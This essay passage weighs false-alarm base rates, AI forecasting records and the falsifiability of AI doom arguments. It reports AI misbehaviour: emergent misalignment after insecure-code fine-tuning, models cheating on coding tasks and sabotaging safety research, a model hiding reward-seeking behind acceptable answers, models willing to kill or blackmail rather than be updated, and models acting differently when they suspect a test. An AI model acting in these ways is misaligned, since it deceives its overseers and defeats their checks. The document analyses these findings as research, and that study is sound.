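Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the study but objected to how it sorted the cases. He argued that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real when nobody had shown any harm, sometimes by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and sometimes by treating a statistical association as a known cause. Even a nonexistent risk could count as real under these criteria. Showing that something is harmless is also hard. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance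 in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. A harmless product would therefore tend to end up among the uncertain cases.

The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on how the cases are sorted. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, the share is one in eight. If we also count the 11 alarms that regulators ignored as false, it rises to 35 percent, but that is too high, because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users. If all the uncertain cases also proved false, the share would be 63 percent.

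In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of public controversies over technology. A generation later, Allan Mazur of Syracuse University examined how 31 of them, from 1948 to 1971, had turned out. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a summary of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not. These judgments are open to dispute. For example, the summary calls a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the uncertain cases.

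Mazur also looked for signs that separated true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT looked weak by both useful signs, although she was right that it harmed wildlife. Warnings about AI give a mixed result. Many come from leading researchers, but few are reports of ordinary research, and most arrive amid much other alarming news.

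### When the disaster doesn't come

A warning can be sound even if the disaster never happens, because people may have prevented it. Hansen and Tickner class the destruction of the ozone layer as a real risk, though critics had listed it as a false alarm. Governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. To tell a false alarm from a disaster that people averted, we can look at places or times where nobody took the precaution.

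In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in about one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine can't be the reason, since most Americans hadn't received it and the virus did not reappear anywhere else in the world. Hansen and Tickner point out that the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

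The early fears about genetic engineering are a less clear-cut case. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, they resumed the work under strict rules, which required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. The rules may have helped prevent an epidemic at first, but none followed even after American authorities relaxed them within a few years and scientists did vastly more of this work. Most of the fear was probably mistaken, but we can't tell whether that was true for the most dangerous experiments, because they stayed under tight control.

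Famine forecasts failed for another reason. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer people that decade, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice had greatly increased harvests in Asia. Plant breeders had developed these varieties to prevent hunger, so in a sense people did avert the disaster. But the breeders had started long before Ehrlich's forecast, and he was wrong largely because he underestimated what they could do.

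A list of failures like these is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. We already know that some alarms have been false, so searching for examples and finding ten adds almost nothing. Someone could also list dangers that people underestimated for decades, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To learn more, we would need to know which kind of mistake is more common, which Mazur tried to show for one period and one kind of risk.

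People who warn about AI make the same mistake when they rely on stories about experts who were too dismissive. They often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often that happens. Experts have also correctly dismissed many perpetual motion machines.

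Even a high rate of false alarms wouldn't be very reassuring. If 19 out of 20 warnings of a given kind came to nothing, the next one would still have about a 5 percent chance of being true.

### How to choose a class

It is safest to choose a reference class before anyone knows its rate. Otherwise people tend to pick the class that gives the answer they want, or to see patterns that aren't there. Officials expected swine flu to return in 1976 partly because of a theory that major flu epidemics came every eleven years, which was based on the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Mazur did better by using a list that Lawless had drawn up for other reasons.

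This test is almost impossible to pass for human extinction, because everyone already knows that no invention has caused it. Lesser harms are more promising. For example, researchers could ask how often a major new technology had killed 10,000 people before most of its makers accepted that it was dangerous. Few people know the answer, so the researchers could agree on the list of technologies first and then have someone else count the cases.

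The cases should also share the mechanism the argument is about. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the process behind the cancer in rats doesn't seem to matter in humans. Similarly, printing and fossil fuels are good comparisons for AI if the question is whether anyone can foresee how a technology will change society over centuries, and on that question Cowen's examples support him. They have little bearing on whether an AI system could act against the people who made it, because neither can act. Successor species differed from their predecessors in intelligence, but nobody designed them. Mercenary armies and colonial trading companies are closer because people created them, gave them power and sometimes lost control of them, though they were made up of human beings. The surprise rates of new rockets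 and reactors can help predict whether AI will fail in ways its developers haven't listed, but not whether such a failure would kill everyone.

Anyone who gives a base rate should also give the rates for the main rival classes. If these all fall between 20 and 40 percent, the choice of class hardly matters. If they range from 1 to 93 percent, past cases have not settled the question, and it is more honest to say, as Kokotajlo allows, that there is no good reference class and people should use other methods. The chef's bank could report its three figures of 30 percent, 67 percent and zero, then find out why the eight restaurants on that street closed. If they failed during two years of roadworks that have since finished, the bank can ignore the 67 percent.

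## How often has AI surprised the people who build and study it?

Existing AI systems are a much closer comparison for future ones than rockets or new drugs are. Their record is short, but it includes several kinds of surprise. Some abilities arrived earlier or later than people forecast. Some systems behaved harmfully in ways nobody had predicted, and others behaved better than people had feared. Surprises about abilities are the easiest to assess because many people made numerical forecasts that others have since scored.

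### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people made predictions on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. On four of the AI questions, both groups had thought the actual outcome unlikely.

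| What AI did | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

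The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who underestimated that was likely to get every one wrong. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures.

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. Their median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Their accuracy also had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, so we can't use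 these scores to decide whose estimate of an AI catastrophe to trust.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people surveyed by the publication AI Digest. Seven of the survey's eleven questions asked for a number.

| Question | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches human experts (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
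| Real software problems solved (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks solved (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks completed (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

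The other four questions concerned OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that models would reach the "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the models did reach it. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training. Still, an event forecast at 30 percent is not much of a surprise on its own. Forecasters thought the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would probably rise, and both did. OpenAI dropped the remaining category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.

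The respondents were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even this group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. They also overestimated progress on software problems and, by a factor of three, how much the public would worry about technology.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Late that year the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think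 About the Future of AI Research*. This matched the forecast for the end of 2030, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

A survey in April and May 2026 produced a similar result with a less fragile measure. Panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

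Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's test scores more often than they have overestimated them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier contest on a forecasting website, also found that forecasters underestimated test scores, but that they overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It found no bias when all the questions were pooled.

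None of these results reveals an unknown unknown. Forecasting contests can only show that people underrated possibilities someone had already thought to ask about, such as a gold medal at the Olympiad. To find possibilities that nobody had thought of, we have to look at how AI systems behaved.

### The model that learned to write insecure code

The best-documented example began as a study by the nonprofit Truthful AI of how much language models can report about themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that the researchers trained models on examples of people making risky choices, such as preferring a 50 percent chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The models then described their own decisions as "bold", although the training examples never used words like "risk".

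Jan Betley and his colleagues next collected 6,000 examples of flawed computer code. In each, a user asks for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code that hackers could exploit and doesn't mention the flaw. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, by training it a little further on this small set of examples.

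As expected, the model wrote insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of that code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. They also asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40. That made them suspicious. Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. Yet in response to harmless questions, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

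The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

They also ran two comparisons to find the cause, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. When they kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for educational purposes, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect. It also seemed to matter that the assistant was slipping the flaws to someone who hadn't asked for them.

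The size of the effect is disputed. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the open model that Betley's group had trained on code. A reader objected that the original 20 percent came from questions Betley's group had picked themselves, and that on questions they had registered in advance the rate was 5.7 percent, hardly different from the 5.2 percent for a model trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The reader also argued that the 40 percent was less remarkable than it looked, because bad medical advice is much closer than computer code to bad advice about marriage. Turner and colleagues replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is still very different from recommending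 that someone murder her husband.

The reader has good reason to object to 20 percent as the headline figure. The effect itself still holds, because training on secure code did not produce it.

### Had anyone predicted it?

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, without telling them about the discovery. They rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the results.

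This is unusually good evidence, because most claims that nobody saw something coming depend on what people remember afterwards. But Evans called it a little survey, and its ratings of surprise don't show how likely people had thought the result was. Someone who had given the result a 10 percent chance and someone who had given it one in a thousand might both have called it "highly surprising".

Some people who have long worried about AI say they expected this sort of result, since they had always thought training would have strange effects. They may have held that general view, but it covers so many outcomes that nobody could have used it to predict that training a model on flawed file-copying code would lead it to praise Hitler. Whether such results confirm theories of doom is a separate question.

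Evans has since offered a partial explanation. A model in training could learn to be an assistant that is malicious about code and kind about everything else, but such a character hardly appears in the text models learn from. A generally malicious assistant is a more familiar pattern, so a model may learn it more easily. This is plausible, but *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports results that don't fit it well. Models trained on unusual aesthetic tastes, with no malicious content, gave misaligned answers in 5.9 percent of coherent responses, and models trained on scatological tastes, also with no malicious content, did so in 4.5 percent. Those rates are close to the original ones for insecure code.

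Evans also suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable, because GPT-4o showed more misalignment than smaller OpenAI models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. Nearly two years after the discovery, researchers can easily reproduce the effect but can't reliably predict how strong it will be.

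### Surprises inside AI companies

Companies have reported cases of their own. Anthropic trained some models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure what they could do without safeguards. According to Evans, these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies the company had not intended, and its staff were using them in development without realising it. By the time this came to light, the insecure-code experiments had already shown that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others, so the case is a better example of an underappreciated risk than of an unknown unknown.

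Anthropic also repeated the insecure-code experiment under conditions closer to its real training. Some of the coding tasks had loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The model learned to cheat on them, and when researchers then let it help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the project. The result was worrying but not unforeseen, since the researchers had set out to test for the effect.

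In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations" during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. But a missing test doesn't prove that nobody had thought of the failure. Someone at the company may have raised it and lost the argument, or may not have had time to write the test.

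OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards it now uses from training to release. In October, the company said that it would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. People have worried for decades about an AI system reaching parts of the world that its makers meant to keep off limits, so at most the particular route or the timing was unforeseen.

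The original discovery of emergent misalignment is the only one of these cases where there is good evidence that experts at the time were not considering the possibility.

### Behaviour that turned out better than feared

Many early writers on AI risk feared that a machine would follow an instruction literally and ignore its purpose. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If you ask a current chatbot how to make your grandmother smile, it will probably suggest something that fits your intent, such as calling her.

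The insecure-code experiments also provide some evidence of this kind. GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers before the researchers retrained it. Training on identical code had very different effects depending on why the user had asked for the code, so the model was evidently sensitive to what people want and not only to their literal words. OpenAI's researchers also found that further training could reverse the misalignment.

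Bostrom had already allowed that his machine might understand perfectly well that nobody wanted paralysed faces, and pursue its goal regardless. Language models therefore count against the early fears because they usually act on their understanding of people when their developers train them to, not merely because they have that understanding.

Others think this good behaviour is shallow. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that the results support a growing suspicion that all current methods of alignment are "highly superficial". Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, concluded that people can steer a model effectively towards any objective, good or bad. If she is right, careful developers can easily train a model to behave well, but anyone able to retrain it after its release could just as easily reverse that. Bostrom was also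 writing about machines far more capable than GPT-4o, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about how they would behave.

It is also fortunate that models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that people can read it. In Anthropic's experiment, a model wrote that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible but that it would tell the user something more acceptable, so anyone who read its reasoning would have seen the deception. Evans thinks current models are poor at controlling which parts of their reasoning they write down. But he says that their reasoning is sometimes too confusing to interpret, and that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning without writing anything.

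The size of these favourable surprises is hard to measure because few early theorists, if any, wrote down how often they expected a chatbot in 2025 to give malicious answers. Their admirers and critics can therefore both quote the passages that suit them.

### Why nobody knows the surprise rate

A surprise rate is the share of a defined set of past cases in which something relevant happened that the experts had not allowed for. The 20 percent figure for insecure code measures how often a single retrained model gave bad answers, so it isn't a surprise rate. To calculate one, we would need to know how many training runs or releases there were and how many of them produced something unexpected.

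Nobody knows how often, partly because developers rarely publish predictions before they train or release a model. Without them, people have to judge what was foreseeable afterwards, when the results seem more obvious.

Published results are also a poor sample, like famous disasters. If 1,000 teams each fine-tuned a model on some odd set of examples, and only the five with startling results wrote papers, readers would see five surprises in five experiments instead of five in 1,000. Companies may have an incentive to keep surprises quiet, since unexpected failures are embarrassing. We don't know which bias is larger.

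Even the rate of bad answers depends on the total used to calculate it. In *Position*, the experimenters asked a model with unusual aesthetic tastes eight questions 150 times each. Another model scored the 1,200 answers for coherence and alignment, and judged 918 of them coherent and 54 misaligned. That is 5.9 percent of the coherent answers but 4.5 percent of all answers. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, and a different cut-off would have given a different rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that two models with the same overall rate can behave badly in quite different ways, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour.

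### How to measure it

A proper measurement would start with forecasts that people register before each experiment or release. It might work like this:

1. An outside group fixes the set of cases in advance, such as 200 training experiments or every major model that five companies release over three years.
2. Before each case, forecasters list the changes in behaviour they expect, good and bad, with a probability for each. They also give a probability that some important change will appear that is not on their list.
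3. The group fixes the tests, the scoring and the cut-offs before anyone sees a result. It tests each model before and after training, and trains a second copy on harmless data for comparison.
4. Judges who don't know the probabilities decide whether each change was on the list and how serious it was.
5. The group publishes every result, including the uneventful ones.

Suppose the forecasters give an average probability of 5 percent to a harmful change that isn't on their list. They should then expect about ten such changes over 200 experiments. If ten occur, they were right about how often they would be surprised, even though they didn't foresee any of the ten. If 30 occur, they badly overestimated how complete their list was. If none occur, they were too worried, because at a true rate of 5 percent the chance of no surprises in 200 independent experiments is less than one in 20,000.

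Parts of this already exist. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight separate behaviours as changes from the original model, with matched harmless training for comparison. But it uses only one training run per model on each set of data because of the cost. Evans says the same training on the same data can produce noticeably different amounts of misalignment, so some of the surprises in such a study could be flukes. Doing each run five times would help, at about five times the cost.

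The wording of the questions needs as much care. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a published figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The institute's report presented the figure as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone who is 60 percent sure of rapid progress, and expects nearly everyone to agree once the outcome is clear, would put the probability at 60 percent but expect the percentage of panellists to be close to either 0 or 100.

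Researchers have also begun training language models to predict the effects of their own training. *Training model to predict its own generalization* reports some early success, but the researchers have not tested the method on results that are truly hard to predict, because they don't have enough examples that smaller models can reproduce. They count emergent misalignment among the less surprising cases. Forecasters who already know about that discovery can't show how predictable it was, so measuring predictability has to start with experiments that nobody has run yet.

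## When is a warning about AI unfalsifiable?

A forecast written down before an experiment can turn out to be wrong. Many warnings about AI, however, concern systems that nobody has built yet, and critics complain that no observation today could show these warnings to be mistaken. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what counts as evidence against a claim.

### Tests that could go either way

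The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the Sun bends starlight by a certain amount, and astronomers could have found a different amount when they measured it in 1919. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save the child needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper thought this ability to fit every case was a weakness, though Adler's followers saw it as a strength.

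Karl Popper didn't think a claim was false just because it was unfalsifiable. For about two thousand years, nobody could test the ancient Greek idea that matter consists of atoms, but it turned out to be broadly right.

Popper's test is too strict for most claims about AI. If someone gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance, neither a catastrophe nor its absence contradicts that estimate. Under the Bayesian version of the test, an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when that hypothesis is true than when its rival is. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If 60 percent of people with a disease have a cough, and so do 20 percent of people without it, a cough has a likelihood ratio of three in favour of the disease. A doctor who started with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, should move to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent, on learning that the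 patient has a cough. If coughs were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be one and the cough would not be evidence either way.

It follows that nobody can reasonably expect a test to move their belief in one particular direction. Their belief now has to equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how probable they think each result is:

belief now = P(result A) × belief after A + P(result B) × belief after B

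Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening, and she is about to learn which of two equally likely results a test produced. If one result would raise her estimate to 30 percent, the other must lower it to 10 percent, because 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. If the reassuring result would leave her estimate at 20 percent, the alarming one must too.

The two changes can differ in size. If she thinks the alarming result has only a 10 percent chance, and it would raise her estimate to 65 percent, the reassuring one should lower it to 15 percent. She can therefore raise her estimate a lot after a rare scandal and lower it only a little after a quiet month, but she does have to lower it.

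For decisions about AI, a claim is effectively unfalsifiable if it is compatible with every observation people could make before it is too late to act.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that developers can't control which goals their AI systems end up with. They predict that if someone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, it will pursue strange goals of its own and kill everyone as a side effect.

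The founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, replied that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They call the book's method closer to theology than to science. They argue that a theory about current training methods should imply something about the systems those methods produce now, though they don't ask for evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. They find no such predictions about current systems in the book.

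Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining everything after the fact. The two men had written about the dangers of AI long before language models appeared. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee these models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet they have always said that the new evidence fitted their theory.

The last complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss good behaviour as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone catches a model plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without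 specific evidence.

The cookies are no evidence against the plot, however, because a poisoner would bring them too. People eat them because poisoners are extremely rare. If one coworker in ten million were a poisoner, and poisoners were ten times as likely as other people to bring cookies, the chance of poison would still be only about one in a million. We have no experience with superintelligent AIs comparable to our long experience with coworkers, so anyone who uses the analogy is assuming the low starting probability that the two sides dispute.

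### Six cases of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence about present systems. Their book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six cases:

- In tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that would spread by itself.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
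- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and a few of these users became psychotic or suicidal.

According to the website, a theory of "alien drives" predicts these cases, while the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice does not. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail one another. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" explains the list better.

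Each side is using a different rival for comparison. The table gives invented probabilities for three observations under each theory.

| Observation | Alien drives | Human drives | Easy to make nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model blackmails someone in a test | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Models admire prose that people find terrible | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Clear instructions almost eliminate a model's misbehaviour | 20% | 30% | 80% |

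With these figures, blackmail is three times as likely under alien drives as under the theory that niceness is easy, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right to count it as evidence. But it is equally likely under alien and human-like drives, so Barnett and colleagues are right that it isn't evidence of anything alien. They go too far in saying that the six cases support the opposite conclusion, because human-like drives would have to make the behaviour more likely than alien drives do, not just explain it. Grok comes closest to meeting that standard, since a system trained on human writing could easily have picked up antisemitism from it. But S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, points out that Grok's instructions had apparently only told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and very few people would respond to that by calling themselves MechaHitler.

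Further down, the same web page has better evidence of strangeness: conversations between language models that turn into gibberish, and bad writing by GPT-5 that other models judge to be delightful. Nobody would expect either from human-like drives. But strangeness alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since one with odd taste in prose might still share its users' goals.

The third row of the table comes from the optimistic side. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* cites an experiment on insider trading in which strongly worded instructions raised the rate of the behaviour to nearly 100 percent when they encouraged it and cut it to nearly 0 when they forbade it. This suggests that many models misbehave because nobody has made clear what they should do. One user's experience doesn't fit that explanation. When he caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on code, it apologised,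 then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.

The six cases are famous failures, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. To distinguish the theories, researchers would need to measure how often each behaviour occurs in a fixed set of tests, and how that rate changes from one model to the next.

Even if AIs turned out to have human-like drives, that alone would not make them safe. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the question of whether AIs are alien a red herring, because one superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too. S.K. adds that controlling AIs with human drives might be no easier than it was to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. The premise that AIs will be alien still matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions that premise because developers first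 train models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them fairly human-like ideas of honesty and harm.

### When is it fair to discount good behaviour?

People often discount good behaviour when it is watched. A shop assistant who returns a dropped wallet in front of the manager has given little evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest assistant returns it 99 percent of the time whether or not the manager is there, while a thief returns it 95 percent of the time when the manager is there and 40 percent of the time when alone. Returning it in front of the manager then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04 in favour of honesty, compared with about 2.5 for returning it alone. If each occasion is independent, ten watched returns multiply the odds of honesty by about 1.5, while ten unwatched returns multiply them by more than 8,000.

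Yudkowsky and Soares think current AI is in the position of the watched assistant. Developers trained it to sound friendly, so it would sound friendly whatever its goals were. They compare this to a model that plays a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Another page on their site, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, warns against assuming that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice. S.K. adds that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so even a malicious one would gain nothing by trying.

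This seems partly fair, but someone who discounts good behaviour also has to say what behaviour would count as evidence. The shop's manager could do this by leaving wallets around when nobody seems to be looking. Yudkowsky and Soares partly meet this condition by saying that we should look at strange and high-pressure situations, where helpful motives and merely similar ones lead to different behaviour.

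They must then also accept the other half of the expected-evidence rule. If scheming in a stressful test supports their theory, its absence from an equally stressful test should count against it, and so should a steady fall in the rate of scheming over several generations of models. It is unclear from their writing whether they accept this. Yudkowsky has said that companies have a decent chance of getting AI-induced psychosis under control, through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". On that reading, the theory is consistent with both the problem and its disappearance.

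They treat a favourable experimental result similarly. Some research suggests that good behaviours go together in a model, much as bad ones did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* answers that a language model switches easily between characters, so what matters is whatever chooses the character. That could well be true, but the answer would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what result would have impressed them.

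An online critic of MIRI used the rule to argue that its theory must have been testable all along. MIRI's researchers had grown more confident over the years, so they must have seen something that supported the theory, and the opposite observation would have made them less confident. Another participant replied that people can also change their minds by thinking, as a mathematician does when she finds a proof. That is a reasonable answer for the confidence that came from thinking, but the researchers should be able to name the observations behind any confidence that came from watching AI.

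### Models that suspect a test

The obvious way to test whether a model will misbehave is to give it a chance to and see what it does. This works less well if the model realises it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

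When a model suspects it is being tested, how strongly a clean result supports its safety depends on how the suspicion changes its behavior. Suppose a safe model always behaves well, while a dangerous one misbehaves in half of the scenarios it takes to be real but in only 5 percent of those it suspects are tests. If the dangerous model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, it will pass about 93 percent of scenarios. An evaluator who starts with a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous should lower her estimate to 11 percent after one clean result if the model never suspects a test. If the model suspects a test 96 percent of the time, she should lower her estimate only to 19 percent, and would need about ten clean results to reach 11 percent.

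Even that is optimistic, because it treats each scenario as an independent chance to catch the model. A model that consistently hid its aims would pass all ten, so clean results are weak evidence, though not worthless. A failed test would still be highly informative, since in this example only a dangerous model fails one.

A model can also consider the possibility of a test without believing it is being tested. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it would have no reason to behave differently there, at least until it saw an opportunity that nobody could have staged. The important thing to measure is how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs, and researchers have begun to do this.

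Their results conflict. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that reducing models' awareness of tests increased covert harmful behaviour and that increasing it reduced such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task on which they tended to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task measured their behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

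A larger comparison, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the other direction. It studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the middle of long tasks, and all six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted its performance in opposite directions.

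These findings are evidence against dismissing every good test result as the model pretending to behave well. If pretense were the usual explanation, models should behave worse in real use, but those six behaved better. The findings offer no reassurance about very high-stakes situations that hardly ever occur in ordinary use.

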